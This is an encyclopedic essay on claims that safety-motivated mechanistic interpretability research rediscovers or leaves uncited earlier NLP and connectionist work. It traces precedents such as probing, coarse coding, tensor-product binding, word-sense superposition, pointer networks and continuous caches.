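# Accusations of rediscovery and uncited prior work in safety-motivated interpretability research

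## Two interpretability communities and what the accusation says

Mechanistic interpretability (MI) research tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a neural network, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. The name dates from 2020. Many people took up MI because they worried about the risks of advanced AI, and for some years they published mainly on their own websites and on forums such as LessWrong. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language, had started earlier and published their analyses of language models at their field's conferences. Since 2023, some NLP researchers and some people inside the MI community have complained publicly that MI work rediscovers, renames or fails to cite others' earlier work.

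Yonatan Belinkov, an NLP researcher at the Technion in Israel, made one of these complaints on Twitter in 2023 about *Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper by Zou, Phan and colleagues from the Center for AI Safety and several universities. He called it important work but said it "fails to engage with a large body of work" that others had published on the subject over the previous five years. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) reprint the post in *Mechanistic?*, their history of the two groups, and say the neglected work included direct precedents and improved baselines.

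Zou's team had described a way to find the pattern of activity inside a language model that goes with a concept such as honesty, and then to shift the model's activity along that pattern. On TruthfulQA, a test whose questions tempt people into common misconceptions, the method raised accuracy by 18.1 percentage points over simply asking the model. The team presented the work as an emerging area. They took its guiding idea from neuroscience, where one school holds that populations of neurons are a better unit of study than single cells and their connections, and wrote that this view "currently has no analogue in machine learning". Their related-work section, at least in the March 2025 revision, cites Belinkov's own survey of the field and several other NLP papers, so his complaint was not only about missing references and may not have been about them at all.

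Complaints like this are partly about credit, which helps researchers get jobs, students and grants. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that charities tied to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful places to give money, have put millions into MI research. The complaints are also about duplicated effort, since time spent reinventing a tool could have gone into improving it. Baselines, the simpler methods or controls that a new method has to beat, matter because they affect whether the results are true. Researchers who don't know the best existing baseline can report a large gain over a weak one, and readers from the same community will probably not notice.

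### The two groups

Focused studies of how neural networks handle grammar began to appear around 2016, most of them on recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time. In 2018 this work got its own workshop, BlackboxNLP. *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*, by the organisers Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen (2019), reports 75 submissions and more than 600 sign-ups. Some contributors altered the input to see how performance changed. Others trained classifiers on a network's internal states, or tried to build networks that are easier to explain. Two papers analysed the attention weights of the transformer, which was then about a year old and is now the design behind large language models.

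The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main learned society, then added a track for such papers to its 2020 conference. The proceedings, *The 58th Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (2020), list it as one of four new tracks among 25, with Belinkov, Alishahi and Chrupała among the track's chairs. So by mid-2020 anyone who wanted to look inside a language model could find a workshop, a conference track and several years of refereed papers. "NLP interpretability" is the usual name for this work and the people who produced it.

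The circuits researchers first studied image classifiers. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argued that the connections between neurons in these networks contain algorithms that people can find and understand. They worked at OpenAI, and their article opened the Circuits thread, a series in the online journal Distill that ran until April 2021. Chris Olah coined the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish this work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a classifier's output. Several members of the team then moved to the AI company Anthropic, where they studied language models. According to the timeline in a talk by Saphra and Wiegreffe, their second series, the Transformer Circuits thread, began in December 2021, and its report on induction heads followed in March 2022.

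The move from vision to language is the main source of the quarrel. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the circuits approach was new and important in computer vision, but that in language its goals and methods directly continued the work of an existing field. They are NLP researchers themselves, and their judgement that it "directly continued" earlier work has to be checked case by case. But the difference they describe is plausible, because a researcher can pioneer a programme in one subject and then take it into another where similar work already exists.

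The division between the groups is more social than technical. Saphra and Wiegreffe classify papers by their lead authors' backgrounds. A paper counts as MI if they entered through the MI or AI-alignment community, and as NLP interpretability if they have close ties to the ACL community. By that rule, the same technique can count as MI in one paper and not in another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a large survey with authors from several camps, likewise describes how people treated work on network internals in NLP and in vision as separate, despite related questions and sometimes similar techniques, until the two lines of work converged under the MI name.

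### What both groups study

A language model turns each word or piece of a word (a token) into a list of thousands of numbers, then revises the list in dozens of layers, one after another. The numbers it produces for a particular input are its *activations*. The model computes them using its weights, which it learns during training and which stay the same for every input.

A *neuron* is a single unit in a network, with an activation that researchers can measure or change. Barez and colleagues give the simple example of a neuron whose activation is large at the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere. If changing that activation by hand also moves the model's output towards or away from blue things, researchers can reasonably conclude that the neuron represents blue. Many neurons activate for several unrelated things, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic.

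A *direction* is a fixed pattern of movement over many dials, such as the first up a lot and the second down a little. The readings on *d* dials are a point in a *d*-dimensional space, and a direction is an arrow in that space. To measure how strongly a set of activations *h* points along a direction φ, one multiplies them entry by entry and adds the products, φ₁h₁ + φ₂h₂ + … If two dials read 3 and 4, the direction (0.6, 0.8) gives 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. The direction (1, 0) gives 3, the reading on the first dial, so a neuron is a special case of a direction. A researcher who studies directions instead of neurons therefore has far more candidates to search.

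A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this part of the picture contains a curve". Olah and colleagues proposed that features are the basic units of neural networks and correspond to directions. In the dial picture, "French" would be a particular pattern across the whole row, present to some degree in every reading. On the strong version of this view, any set of activations is approximately a sum h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where each φ is the direction of one feature and each α is how much of that feature the input contains. Barez and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis with counterexamples, and allow a feature to be a curved surface or some other shape. The word also complicates literature searches. In older machine learning work, a "feature" is usually an attribute of the input data supplied by the researcher, so a search for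 the word returns papers that use it in that sense and can miss papers that describe the same idea in other terms.

An *attention head* moves information between positions in the text. The current token supplies a list of numbers *q* (the query), and every available token *j* supplies a list kⱼ (the key) of the same length, *d*. The head gives token *j* a weight proportional to exp(q·kⱼ/√d), with the weights scaled to sum to one. It then blends information from the tokens according to these weights and adds the result to the numbers that represent the current token. A transformer has many heads in each layer. Induction heads have caused the most argument. Given the sequence A B A B A, an induction head puts its weight on the token that came after an earlier A, so the model predicts B.

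Finally, a *probe* is a simple classifier trained on activations to test what information they contain. For example, a researcher might record the activations for a few thousand nouns, label each noun as singular or plural, and train a classifier to predict the label from the activations. If it does well on new nouns, the activations contain information about grammatical number. In 2019, Alishahi and colleagues counted four names for this procedure: auxiliary task, diagnostic classifier, probing and decoding.

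Zhang and Bowman trained probes on an untrained recurrent network with random weights and could still recover parts of speech with quite high accuracy. They explained that the random states preserved the identity of nearby words, which the probe could use to predict parts of speech. A high score may therefore reflect what the probe learned rather than what the model learned. Later NLP researchers responded by introducing control tasks and limiting the complexity of probes. A researcher who reinvented probing in 2023 without knowing this work could omit the random-network baseline, get a high score, and claim that a model represents something when the experiment has not shown it.

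### Four complaints that people run together

A critic who writes that MI "reinvents" things may be making any of four charges, and evidence for one is often irrelevant to another.

Sometimes the charge is that the idea was old. Barez and colleagues point out that Geoffrey Hinton and co-authors discussed in 1986 how a network can spread the representation of a concept over many units. One passage in an old text is enough to prove this charge. The charge also detracts least from later authors' contributions, because a conjecture can be in print for decades before anybody shows that it holds in a trained network or works out when it fails.

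Some accusations concern older methods, such as activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes in the output. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that Neel Nanda, a leading MI researcher, attributed it to a 2022 paper in his popular guide from the same year. They trace its first use on neural networks to two 2020 papers. Reusing a method is ordinary science, and applying it to a new kind of model can itself be a contribution. The harm comes when a new name or a wrong attribution keeps researchers from learning about the method's known faults.

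The charge that a finding was old is more serious. It is also harder to prove, because someone must have already run a comparable experiment and got the same result. Earlier work often comes close without matching. NLP researchers had catalogued individual attention heads with predictable behaviour by 2019, but Saphra and Wiegreffe, who are critical of MI on other points, credit the work on induction heads with going further and explaining how pairs of heads interact. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, summarise the MI side's reply in similar terms, saying that its detailed mechanistic explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave. This is a reasonable kind of reply to a charge about findings, but it doesn't address a charge about methods.

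The remaining charge is that the authors knew the earlier work and did not cite it. A missing citation cannot show this, because people who publish in different places miss each other's papers. Many NLP researchers were likewise unaware that an MI community was growing on forums they did not read. Better evidence would be an earlier paper in which the same authors cite the work, or a comment that pointed it out to them before they published.

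Belinkov's complaint does not fit neatly under any of these because he used the word "engage". Papers can cite earlier work without engaging with it if they mention it in half a sentence but don't compare their results with its method or address its objections.

### Three questions for each case

To keep the charges apart, it helps to put the same questions to every pair of earlier and later results:

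1. Did the earlier work state the same claim?
2. Did it show the claim in a comparable trained system?
3. Did the later authors know of it, and did they say so?

"Trained" matters in the second question because only a network that learned its weights from data can show that training produces a mechanism. A network with weights set by hand proves only that the mechanism is possible. "Comparable" is a matter of degree, and people will disagree about it.

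The paper by Zou and colleagues can serve as a test case. Saphra and Wiegreffe do not list the precedents that Belinkov had in mind, but one candidate is the paper by Giulianelli and co-authors that won the best-paper award at the first BlackboxNLP workshop. They used probes to find when and where a language model stores whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, which it needs to choose between "is" and "are". They then used the probe's mistakes to adjust the model's internal state in the direction that would have made the probe right. Alishahi and colleagues report that this adjustment also improved the model's word prediction.

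Both teams read a property off a model's internal state and altered that state to change the model's behaviour. Giulianelli's team studied grammatical number, while Zou's team studied concepts such as honesty and power-seeking and worked by default without the labelled examples that an ordinary probe requires. The 2018 model was also a trained language model, but it was recurrent and tiny beside the transformers of 2023. The related-work section of *Representation Engineering* does not mention Giulianelli. It cites a 2021 paper in the same tradition by Elazar and co-authors, who removed probe directions from a model's activations and measured how much worse the model became at selected tasks. Zou and colleagues write that they build on this line of work. On this evidence, the method had a close precedent from five years earlier, but the 2018 result does not anticipate the findings about honesty,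 and nothing in the reference list suggests that Zou's team was hiding what it knew.

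## Distributed representations before the circuits papers, 1981–2018

Critics of MI can point to decades-old work relevant to superposition, the idea that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. Most of this work comes from connectionism, a research programme that models thinking with networks of simple units loosely resembling neurons. Connectionists in the 1980s, mainly psychologists and computer scientists interested in memory and language, had to decide how a network should represent a concept. The obvious scheme gives each concept its own unit. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) called this a local representation and argued for an alternative in which a concept is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit helps represent many concepts.

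One attraction of distributed representations was that they generalise. When a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, it adjusts the connections from the units active for "chimpanzee". Many of those units are also active for "gorilla", so the network becomes more likely to infer that gorillas like onions too. In a local scheme, where each concept has its own unit, this happens only if the designer adds a separate process for it. Hinton had simulated a very simple version of generalisation through shared units in 1981.

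### Coarse coding

The other attraction of distributed representations was their efficient use of units. Hinton and colleagues considered a network that records where a dot lies on a square sheet, using units that are either on or off. With a hundred units, one could divide the sheet into a ten-by-ten grid and give each small square its own unit. A dot that moves straight across the sheet then passes through only ten positions that the network can tell apart.

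If the squares are replaced with a hundred large, overlapping circles placed at random, and each unit is on whenever the dot is inside its circle, the set of active units changes every time the dot crosses the edge of a circle. If each circle has a radius of a quarter of the sheet's width, a dot crossing the middle of the sheet meets an edge about 80 times. The code as a whole therefore locates the dot far more precisely than before, even though each unit is less precise. Hinton and colleagues called this coarse coding and showed that, for *n* units with zones of radius *r* in a space of *k* dimensions, accuracy grows in proportion to n·rᵏ⁻¹. The position and orientation of an edge in three-dimensional space take six numbers to specify, so doubling the radius there makes the code 2⁵ = 32 times as accurate.

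Coarse coding only works if few things are present at once. When two dots fall inside the same circles, the active units no longer show where either dot is. As a rule of thumb, the circles should be about as wide as the usual distance between dots that appear together. If there are so many dots that about half the units in a fine grid would be on, coarse coding works worse than the fine grid. This sparsity condition recurs in most later work on the subject.

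A network can easily represent more items than it has units if it handles them one at a time. Ten on-off units, for example, have 1,024 possible patterns, enough for 1,024 items. It is hard to get the right effects from each pattern through simple weighted connections, and to keep several items apart when they are present together.

The 1986 chapter has a calculation about the first of these difficulties. A network has to turn the spelling of a word into its meaning, which Hinton and colleagues treated as a set of small elements. Between the two lies a middle layer, where each unit responds to a whole set of words and sends support to every element that occurs in the meaning of any of them. An element becomes active only if all the active middle units support it. The correct elements therefore always get through, and the only possible error is that a wrong element happens to receive support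 from every active unit. The probability of this is

f = [1 − (1 − p)ʷ⁻¹]ᵘ

where *p* is the share of words whose meaning contains the element, *w* is the number of words that each middle unit serves, and *u* is the number of middle units that each word activates. With u = 10 and w = 20, the network has twice as many words as middle units. If an element occurs in one word in a hundred, the chance of a false alarm is then about 2.5 in 100 million. If it occurs in one word in ten, the chance is 23%. So by 1986 there was a published argument that a layer can serve more items than it has units, together with an error rate that depends on sparsity.

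Hinton and colleagues chose the patterns in that calculation themselves, but they also trained a small network with 20 middle units on 20 three-letter words with randomly chosen meanings. After long training, it produced the right meaning 99.9% of the time, and each middle unit served many words. Removing one unit usually made several words slightly less reliable instead of wiping out one word. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of them it produced the exact meaning of another word. The researchers compared this to patients with brain damage who read "peach" aloud as "apricot". Because the network had as many middle units as words, only the formula, not the experiment, supports the claim about having more items than units.

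### Adding patterns together

Keeping several items apart is harder. If a network represents "Anna thanked Ben" by adding a pattern for Anna to a pattern for Ben, it gets the same sum for "Ben thanked Anna". Connectionists called this the binding problem. Hinton's 1981 model of semantic networks avoided it by giving each role its own group of units, so "Clyde is grey" put one pattern in the group for the thing and another in the group for its colour. *Shape Representation in Parallel Systems* (Hinton, 1981) dealt with a related difficulty for shapes, which are made of parts in particular places. The 1986 chapter describes a more economical solution, also from 1981, which combines each part with its role to make a new pattern, then adds up the new patterns over one set of units.

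Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, gave this proposal an exact mathematical form. He began the work as a reply to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who had argued that connectionist networks could not properly represent structured objects such as sentences. Smolensky treated a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler. In the example, Anna fills the role of thanker and Ben the role of the person thanked. Every filler has a vector *f* and every role a vector *r*. To bind them, one multiplies each entry of *f* by each entry of *r*, which gives a table of products called the outer product or tensor product, f ⊗ r. The whole structure is the sum of these tables:

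s = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

Let Anna be the vector (1, 2) and Ben (2, 1), and let the thanker role be (1, 0) and the thanked role (0, 1). Anna's table has the rows (1, 0) and (2, 0), and Ben's has the rows (0, 2) and (0, 1). Their sum has the rows (1, 2) and (2, 1). To find who did the thanking, one multiplies each row entry by entry with the thanker role and adds the products within that row. The two sums give (1, 2), which is exactly Anna's vector.

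That worked because the two role vectors are at right angles. Suppose the thanked role is (0.6, 0.8) instead. Ben's table becomes (1.2, 1.6) and (0.6, 0.8), and the sum of the two tables becomes (2.2, 1.6) and (2.6, 0.8). The same question now gets the answer (2.2, 2.6), which is Anna plus 0.6 times Ben. It still points more nearly in Anna's direction than in Ben's, though not by much. Smolensky called the unwanted part an intrusion and proved that its weight, relative to the correct filler, is

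(rᵢ · rⱼ) / ‖rᵢ‖² = cos θ · ‖rⱼ‖ / ‖rᵢ‖

where θ is the angle between the two roles. Here both roles have length 1 and the cosine is 0.6.

A different query vector removes the intrusion. Multiplying the rows by (1, −0.75) gives (1, 2) again, because (1, −0.75) is at right angles to the thanked role and has a product of exactly 1 with the thanker role. Smolensky showed that such a vector exists for every role as long as the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Two dimensions allow at most two such roles. If a third role points in a new direction, say the place where the thanking happened, no query vector in the plane can be at right angles to both of the roles it has to ignore, so some interference is unavoidable.

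Smolensky calculated how much roles intrude on one another, supposing that a structure has an unlimited number of them and that each gets a random vector of length 1 in *N* dimensions. The average intrusion of one role into another is then about √(2 / π(N − 1)), or 0.08 for 100 dimensions. These intrusions add up as more bindings go into the sum. Their expected total reaches the size of the correct signal at about 13 bindings in 100 dimensions and about 126 in 10,000 dimensions. He considered this very conservative, since it adds up absolute sizes and in practice positive and negative errors partly cancel. Retrieval gets gradually noisier rather than failing at a fixed limit, which he called graceful saturation.

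Smolensky explicitly claimed that a network could use more vectors than it has dimensions, and he gave a formula for the resulting interference. He even wrote of an infinite number of roles in a finite network. But a designer chooses these vectors or draws them at random, and Smolensky didn't show that training would produce them. He expected other connectionists to object that a network should learn its own representations. He answered that the learning rules of the time were probably too weak. He also argued, as a mechanistic interpretability researcher might have thirty years later, that even if a network did learn its representations, somebody would still have to explain how they worked. He wrote that "mere observation has proved woefully inadequate" for explaining networks much simpler than one that handles language.

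Tensor products also get large. Binding a filler of 100 numbers to a role of 100 numbers takes 10,000 numbers, and binding the result to another role takes a million. Tony Plate, who worked with Hinton in Toronto, avoided this growth in 1991 with holographic reduced representations. He added the products together in groups by circular convolution, zⱼ = Σₖ fₖ rⱼ₋ₖ, where the index wraps round at the end of the list. The binding of two 100-number vectors is then another 100-number vector. A reverse operation gives back a noisy copy of the filler, which the system replaces with the closest match from a list of known vectors. Plate used random vectors, so his patterns were designed too. His scheme also allowed more known vectors than dimensions, because random vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another.

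By this time connectionists so commonly added patterns over the same units that the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the practice to define distribution. In his dissertation, *Distributed Representation* (1989), he complained that researchers claimed to find distributed representations everywhere but described them in very different ways. He proposed that these representations share semantic superposition, in which a single state represents many contents over the same space. The psychologist Michael Dawson objects in a textbook chapter, *Local versus Distributed Representations* (LibreTexts), that superposition does not always distinguish connectionist representations from the symbols of classical AI, for example when a network represents a concept as a collection of features.

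Van Gelder was analysing a concept and did not design or train a network to support his definition. The definition also doesn't specify how many contents there are, so two patterns added together over a thousand units count as superposed even though there is ample room to keep them apart. So a passage from this period that uses the word "superposition" doesn't by itself show that its author had the later idea. Smolensky's calculation about random roles comes much closer to that idea than van Gelder's definition.

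### When a network stops sharing

Adding patterns can destroy information. In one of Smolensky's examples, letters are paired, and the roles are "first" and "second". To hold the pairs *ab* and *cd* together, a network adds four bindings: *a* first, *b* second, *c* first and *d* second. The pairs *ad* and *cb* have the same four bindings, so they have the same sum. Psychologists call this kind of ambiguity the superposition catastrophe and usually cite Christoph von der Malsburg's 1986 work for it.

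In 1969 Charles Gross and co-workers found a neuron in a macaque's brain that responded selectively to pictures of hands, and over the next four decades researchers reported dozens of similar cases. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, argued in 2009 that these findings were compatible with local representations in the brain and posed a problem for distributed ones. Plaut and McClelland replied in 2010, in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, that connectionists had never required many units to be active at once. They wrote that a network learns its representations, and that whether many or few units are active depends on the task. They also pointed out that a code is local or distributed only relative to a particular set of things. In a well-known model of reading, for example, the units for letters are a local code for letters and a distributed code for words.

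Plaut and McClelland used the word "multiplex" for roughly what the circuits researchers later called polysemantic neurons. They also quoted an estimate, based on recordings from human patients, that each neuron in and around the hippocampus may respond to between 50 and 150 different objects. If so, a neuron may appear to respond to only one thing in an experiment because the experimenters showed only a small number of pictures.

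Bowers, Vankov, Damian and Davis then studied which representations a network learns when none are imposed on it. In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014), they trained a recurrent network to hold several words at once over one set of units, without regard to word order. Individual units came to respond to a single letter or word, and more of these selective units developed when the network had to hold more words at once. The researchers attributed this to the superposition catastrophe, in which patterns that share units become ambiguous when they are active together. Separate units for separate words avoid this ambiguity, so training favours them. They suggested that the cortex has selective neurons for the same reason, because short-term memory also has to hold several things at once.

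The link between the number of words and the number of selective units is good evidence for this explanation, and better than the mere presence of such units would be. But other networks held several items without becoming selective. One that Matthew Botvinick and David Plaut trained in 2006 to repeat lists of letters in order used a distributed code. In *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information* (2015), Bowers, Vankov and colleagues investigated the difference. They built a network with 200 hidden units and made up 1,000 possible words, each with three phonemes from a set of 30. They trained one copy on 30 of the words and another on 300, until each could repeat half of all lists of six familiar words. The copy trained on 30 words failed almost completely on unfamiliar words, while the copy trained on 300 repeated them very well.

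Only the second copy had developed selective units. Bowers and colleagues confirmed this by removing hidden units one at a time and measuring the effect on recall. They then checked earlier models and found that those that coped with new items had selective units, while those that failed, including the 2006 network, did not. Having to hold several things at once is therefore not enough to stop a network from sharing its units. It seems the network must also have to cope with new combinations.

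Unlike Smolensky's and Plate's schemes, these networks learned their representations. But Bowers and colleagues did not claim to have found more features than dimensions, and the 2015 network did not need to represent more, because its 200 hidden units were enough to give each of the 30 phonemes its own unit.

### The senses of a word

One claim that a trained system represents more features than it has dimensions came from natural language processing. A word embedding gives each word a vector, a list of typically a few hundred numbers that a program learns from the words that tend to occur nearby. Words with similar meanings get similar vectors. Word2vec and GloVe, the best-known methods in the mid-2010s, give each spelling a single vector, so "tie" has only one, although it can mean a piece of clothing, a drawn match or the act of fastening something.

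Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, found that the single vector is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors that the separate senses would have had:

v(tie) ≈ α₁ v(tie₁) + α₂ v(tie₂) + α₃ v(tie₃) + …

Computer scientists at Princeton wrote that a word's senses "reside in linear superposition" within its vector. The final version of their paper appeared in 2018 in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, a natural language processing journal.

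They first explained why this should happen. Their theory starts from an idealised model of how text is produced. Each point in a text has a topic, represented by a vector *c*, and a word *w* with vector v_w appears with a probability proportional to exp(c · v_w), so the most likely words are those whose vectors point the same way as the topic. From this they derived that one can approximate a word's vector by averaging the vectors of the words around it over all its occurrences, then applying a linear transformation that is the same for every word.

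Suppose "tie" occurs 1,000 times in a collection of texts, 700 times as clothing and 300 times as a drawn match. The average over all 1,000 contexts is 0.7 times the average over the clothing contexts plus 0.3 times the average over the match contexts. A linear transformation preserves weighted sums, so the vector for "tie" is 0.7 times the clothing vector plus 0.3 times the match vector. The weights are the relative frequencies of the senses. Word2vec and GloVe produce their vectors by solving complicated optimisation problems, not by averaging, so nobody could assume in advance that the vectors would have such a simple structure.

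Arora and colleagues tested the steps separately. They estimated the linear transformation from two thirds of the words and used it to predict the vectors of the remaining third. The predictions had an average cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.96 with the real vectors, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Without the transformation, the similarity was about 0.58.

Next they made artificial ambiguous words by replacing every occurrence of two unrelated words with a single invented one, then training a vector for it on the altered text. Each invented word had two known senses whose true vectors they already had. With ten such pairs, the trained vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the weighted sums that the theory predicts. When they replaced about 90% of the vocabulary this way, the similarity was still above 0.7. Even with ten pairs, though, the agreement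 was far from exact, with a squared error around 30% of the squared length of the predicted vector.

Arora and colleagues tested real ambiguous words using WordNet, a dictionary database that lists each word's senses with definitions and examples. They turned the text for each sense into a vector and measured how close the word's own vector came to some weighted sum of these sense vectors. The average cosine was between 0.72 and 0.76 for three embedding methods, while a random vector in 300 dimensions would score about 0.1 against three others. This random baseline is easy to beat, however, because all the definitions of a word come from an entry about that word. The test makes it plausible that the senses are in the vector, but it provides little evidence about whether each has the weight the theory predicts.

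The theory does not show how to find the senses when nobody has labelled them. A single vector can be written as a sum of others in infinitely many ways. Arora and colleagues got round this by analysing all words at once. The clothing sense of "tie" should have something in common with "shoe" and "jacket", so they looked for a limited stock of directions, which they called atoms of discourse, from which one could build every word in the vocabulary with only a few atoms each. In symbols, they looked for atoms A₁, …, A_m and coefficients α that minimise

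Σ_w ‖v_w − Σⱼ α_wⱼ Aⱼ‖²

with at most *k* coefficients different from zero for each word. This is sparse coding, also known as sparse dictionary learning. Neuroscientists had used it since the 1990s, and other NLP researchers had already applied it to word vectors, as Arora and colleagues acknowledged. The related mathematics of compressed sensing deals with when one can recover a sparse signal from fewer measurements than it has entries.

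The word vectors had 300 dimensions and were trained on a three-billion-token copy of Wikipedia. The best settings were about 2,000 atoms and at most five atoms per word; allowing more than five mostly added noise. Arora and colleagues chose the number of atoms by running the procedure several times from different random starting points. A large share of the atoms from one run had a close counterpart in another, and merging two sets and removing duplicates left a set about as large as either original. This is some evidence that the atoms reflect the data rather than chance in the procedure. The researchers excluded around 100 atoms that seemed to have no meaning.

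The first atom for "tie" lay close to "trousers", "blouse" and "waistcoat", the second to "season", "teams" and "winning", the third to "scoreline", "goalless" and "equaliser", and the fourth to "wires" and "cables". The fifth lay close to "operatic" and "soprano" and seems to be a mistake. Arora and colleagues say that the last one or two atoms for a word are often wrong. Most coefficients were positive, although the method did not require this.

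They also tested whether the atoms were useful. In one standard task, a program groups about 40 short texts containing an ambiguous word by the sense of that word. The atoms did better than two earlier methods that trained a separate vector for every sense, and about as well as a third. In a task that involves rating how similar two words are in context, the correlation with human judgements was 0.652, compared with 0.657 for the best competitor.

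The team built a test that people could also take, using 200 ambiguous words with a total of 704 senses, each described by eight related words. For each ambiguous word, the program received 20 senses, some belonging to other words, and had to pick the right ones. When it picked four, 65% of its choices were correct and it found 75% of the true senses. Graduate students who were not native English speakers did about equally well. For this test, the program used the word's own vector as well as the atoms, because 2,000 atoms are too few to distinguish all the senses in a dictionary.

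This work comes closer than any other from the period to superposition as the circuits papers define it. It has nearly seven atoms for every dimension, a program learned the word vectors from ordinary text, and the researchers recovered the atoms without labels. The equation for "tie" has the same form as the equation mechanistic interpretability researchers use to write a model's activations as a sum of feature directions.

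The resemblance is limited. A word embedding gives "tie" the same vector in a sentence about shirts as in one about football. That vector is a sum of the word's senses, weighted by how common each one is, but a given sentence normally uses only one of them. The features that add up in a language model's activations are supposed to be present together in one input, such as being in French and being about cooking. Arora and colleagues' explanation does not carry over to that case because it depends on averaging over thousands of contexts.

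## Copying mechanisms and induction heads, 2015–2022

Induction heads predict whatever followed an earlier copy of the current token. Their possible precedents are much more recent than those for superposition, and most come from NLP. From 2015 on, engineers built similar rules into their networks because the networks of the time were bad at copying. A typical summariser or translator chose each word from a fixed vocabulary, so it could not write a name outside that vocabulary even when the name appeared in the source text.

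### Models built to copy

The copy models grew out of attention, which researchers had added to translation networks in 2014. Instead of using the attention weights to blend information from the input words, Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly (2015), in *Pointer Networks*, used the weights themselves as the output. For each input item *j*, their network computes a score

uⱼ = v · tanh(W₁eⱼ + W₂d)

where eⱼ is the network's state for that item, d is its current state as it writes the output, and training sets v, W₁ and W₂. A softmax, which turns scores into probabilities that add up to one, then gives the probability of choosing each item. One of the test problems was to list the points on the outer boundary of a set of points. With 50 points, the pointer network got the whole boundary right 72.6% of the time, compared with 38.9% for a network with ordinary attention.

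The idea came from looking at a trained network. Vinyals and colleagues saw that ordinary attention, trained on the boundary problem, was already "pointing" at the correct answer, and they then built this behaviour into the design.

*Incorporating Copying Mechanism in Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (Gu, Lu and colleagues, 2016) applied a similar idea to language. Its model, CopyNet, reads a source text and writes a new one. At each step it can generate a word from its vocabulary or copy one from the source, and the two options compete within a single softmax.

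CopyNet also has a component called selective read, which is a close precedent for induction. After CopyNet writes a word, this component finds the same word in the source and passes on the network's state for that position, which carries information about both the word and its location. Gu and colleagues suggested that the network could use this information to move one step to the right and copy the next word. If the source contains "A B" and CopyNet has just written A, it would tend to write B.

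Gu and colleagues built in the search for the matching word, but CopyNet had to learn to move to the word after it. They hypothesized that it did, but said this was hard to verify directly. Their main evidence was that a trained CopyNet could copy fairly long runs of words outside its vocabulary, where it had no meanings to go by. They also tested it on random symbols. When it had to write out a stretch of up to 15 symbols twice, CopyNet got 98.3% of cases exactly right, against 22.3% for a network with ordinary attention and 1.5% for one without attention. When it had to copy two separate stretches, it got 77.5% right, while neither of the other networks reached 3%.

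A simpler design became well known in summarisation. See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, gave their network a switch p_gen, a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at each step. It sets how much to rely on generating and how much on copying:

P(w) = p_gen · P_vocab(w) + (1 − p_gen) · Σ aᵢ

The sum is over the attention weights aᵢ at every position where the word *w* occurs in the source. Suppose an article mentions "Buhari" twice, the network gives those positions weights of 0.5 and 0.2, and p_gen is 0.6. If the name is outside the vocabulary, its P_vocab is zero, but it still gets a probability of (1 − 0.6) × (0.5 + 0.2) = 0.28.

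See and colleagues tested this on news articles, scoring each summary by the words it shared with a human-written one. Copying raised the score from 31.3 to 36.4 and added only 1,153 parameters to a network of about 21.5 million. Adding a separate mechanism to reduce repetition raised it to 39.5, slightly below the 40.3 they got by using the first three sentences of each article as the summary.

### The continuous cache

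CopyNet and the pointer-generator copy from a source text into a separate output, whereas a language model continues a single text. The closest precedent for copying within a single text is the continuous cache that Grave, Joulin and Usunier (2016) added to recurrent networks in *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache*. They started from the fact that words cluster in particular documents. For example, "tiger" makes up 2.8% of the words on Wikipedia's page about tigers, but 0.0037% of the words on Wikipedia as a whole. Speech-recognition researchers had exploited this clustering since the late 1980s with cache models, which raise the probability of recently used words. Grave and colleagues cited this work and named their model after it.

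An ordinary cache ignores context, so it raises "tiger" equally everywhere on the page. The continuous cache also stores the situation in which each word appeared. At every position *i*, it saves the network's hidden state hᵢ, which summarises the text so far, together with the word that came next, xᵢ₊₁. To make a prediction at position *t*, it compares the present state with all the saved ones:

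p_cache(w) ∝ Σ exp(θ hₜ · hᵢ), summed over every earlier *i* whose next word was *w*

The cache assigns probability to words that appeared earlier in the text, giving more weight to those that followed states similar to the present one. Suppose a novel has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the network has just read "Mrs" again. If the present state has a dot product of 2 with the state at the earlier "Mrs" and 0 with two other saved states, and θ is 1, the words that followed those states get weights of e² ≈ 7.4, 1 and 1. "Dursley" then gets 79% of the cache's probability. The final prediction mixes the cache's probabilities with the network's own: p = (1 − λ)p_vocab + λp_cache. The cache needs no training, so Grave and colleagues added it to trained networks and chose only θ and λ, by trying values on held-out text.

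They measured the results in perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. On a small collection of Wikipedia articles, perplexity fell from 99.3 to 81.6 with a cache of 100 words and to 68.9 with 2,000. It fell less, from 48.7 to 40.8, for a network trained on about 50 times as much text. In another test, the network had to guess the last word of a passage from a novel. Perplexity fell from 4,088 to 138 on a set where most passages already contained the answer. It rose from 94 to 129 on a control set where few did, because λ is fixed and the cache copies even when copying is inappropriate.

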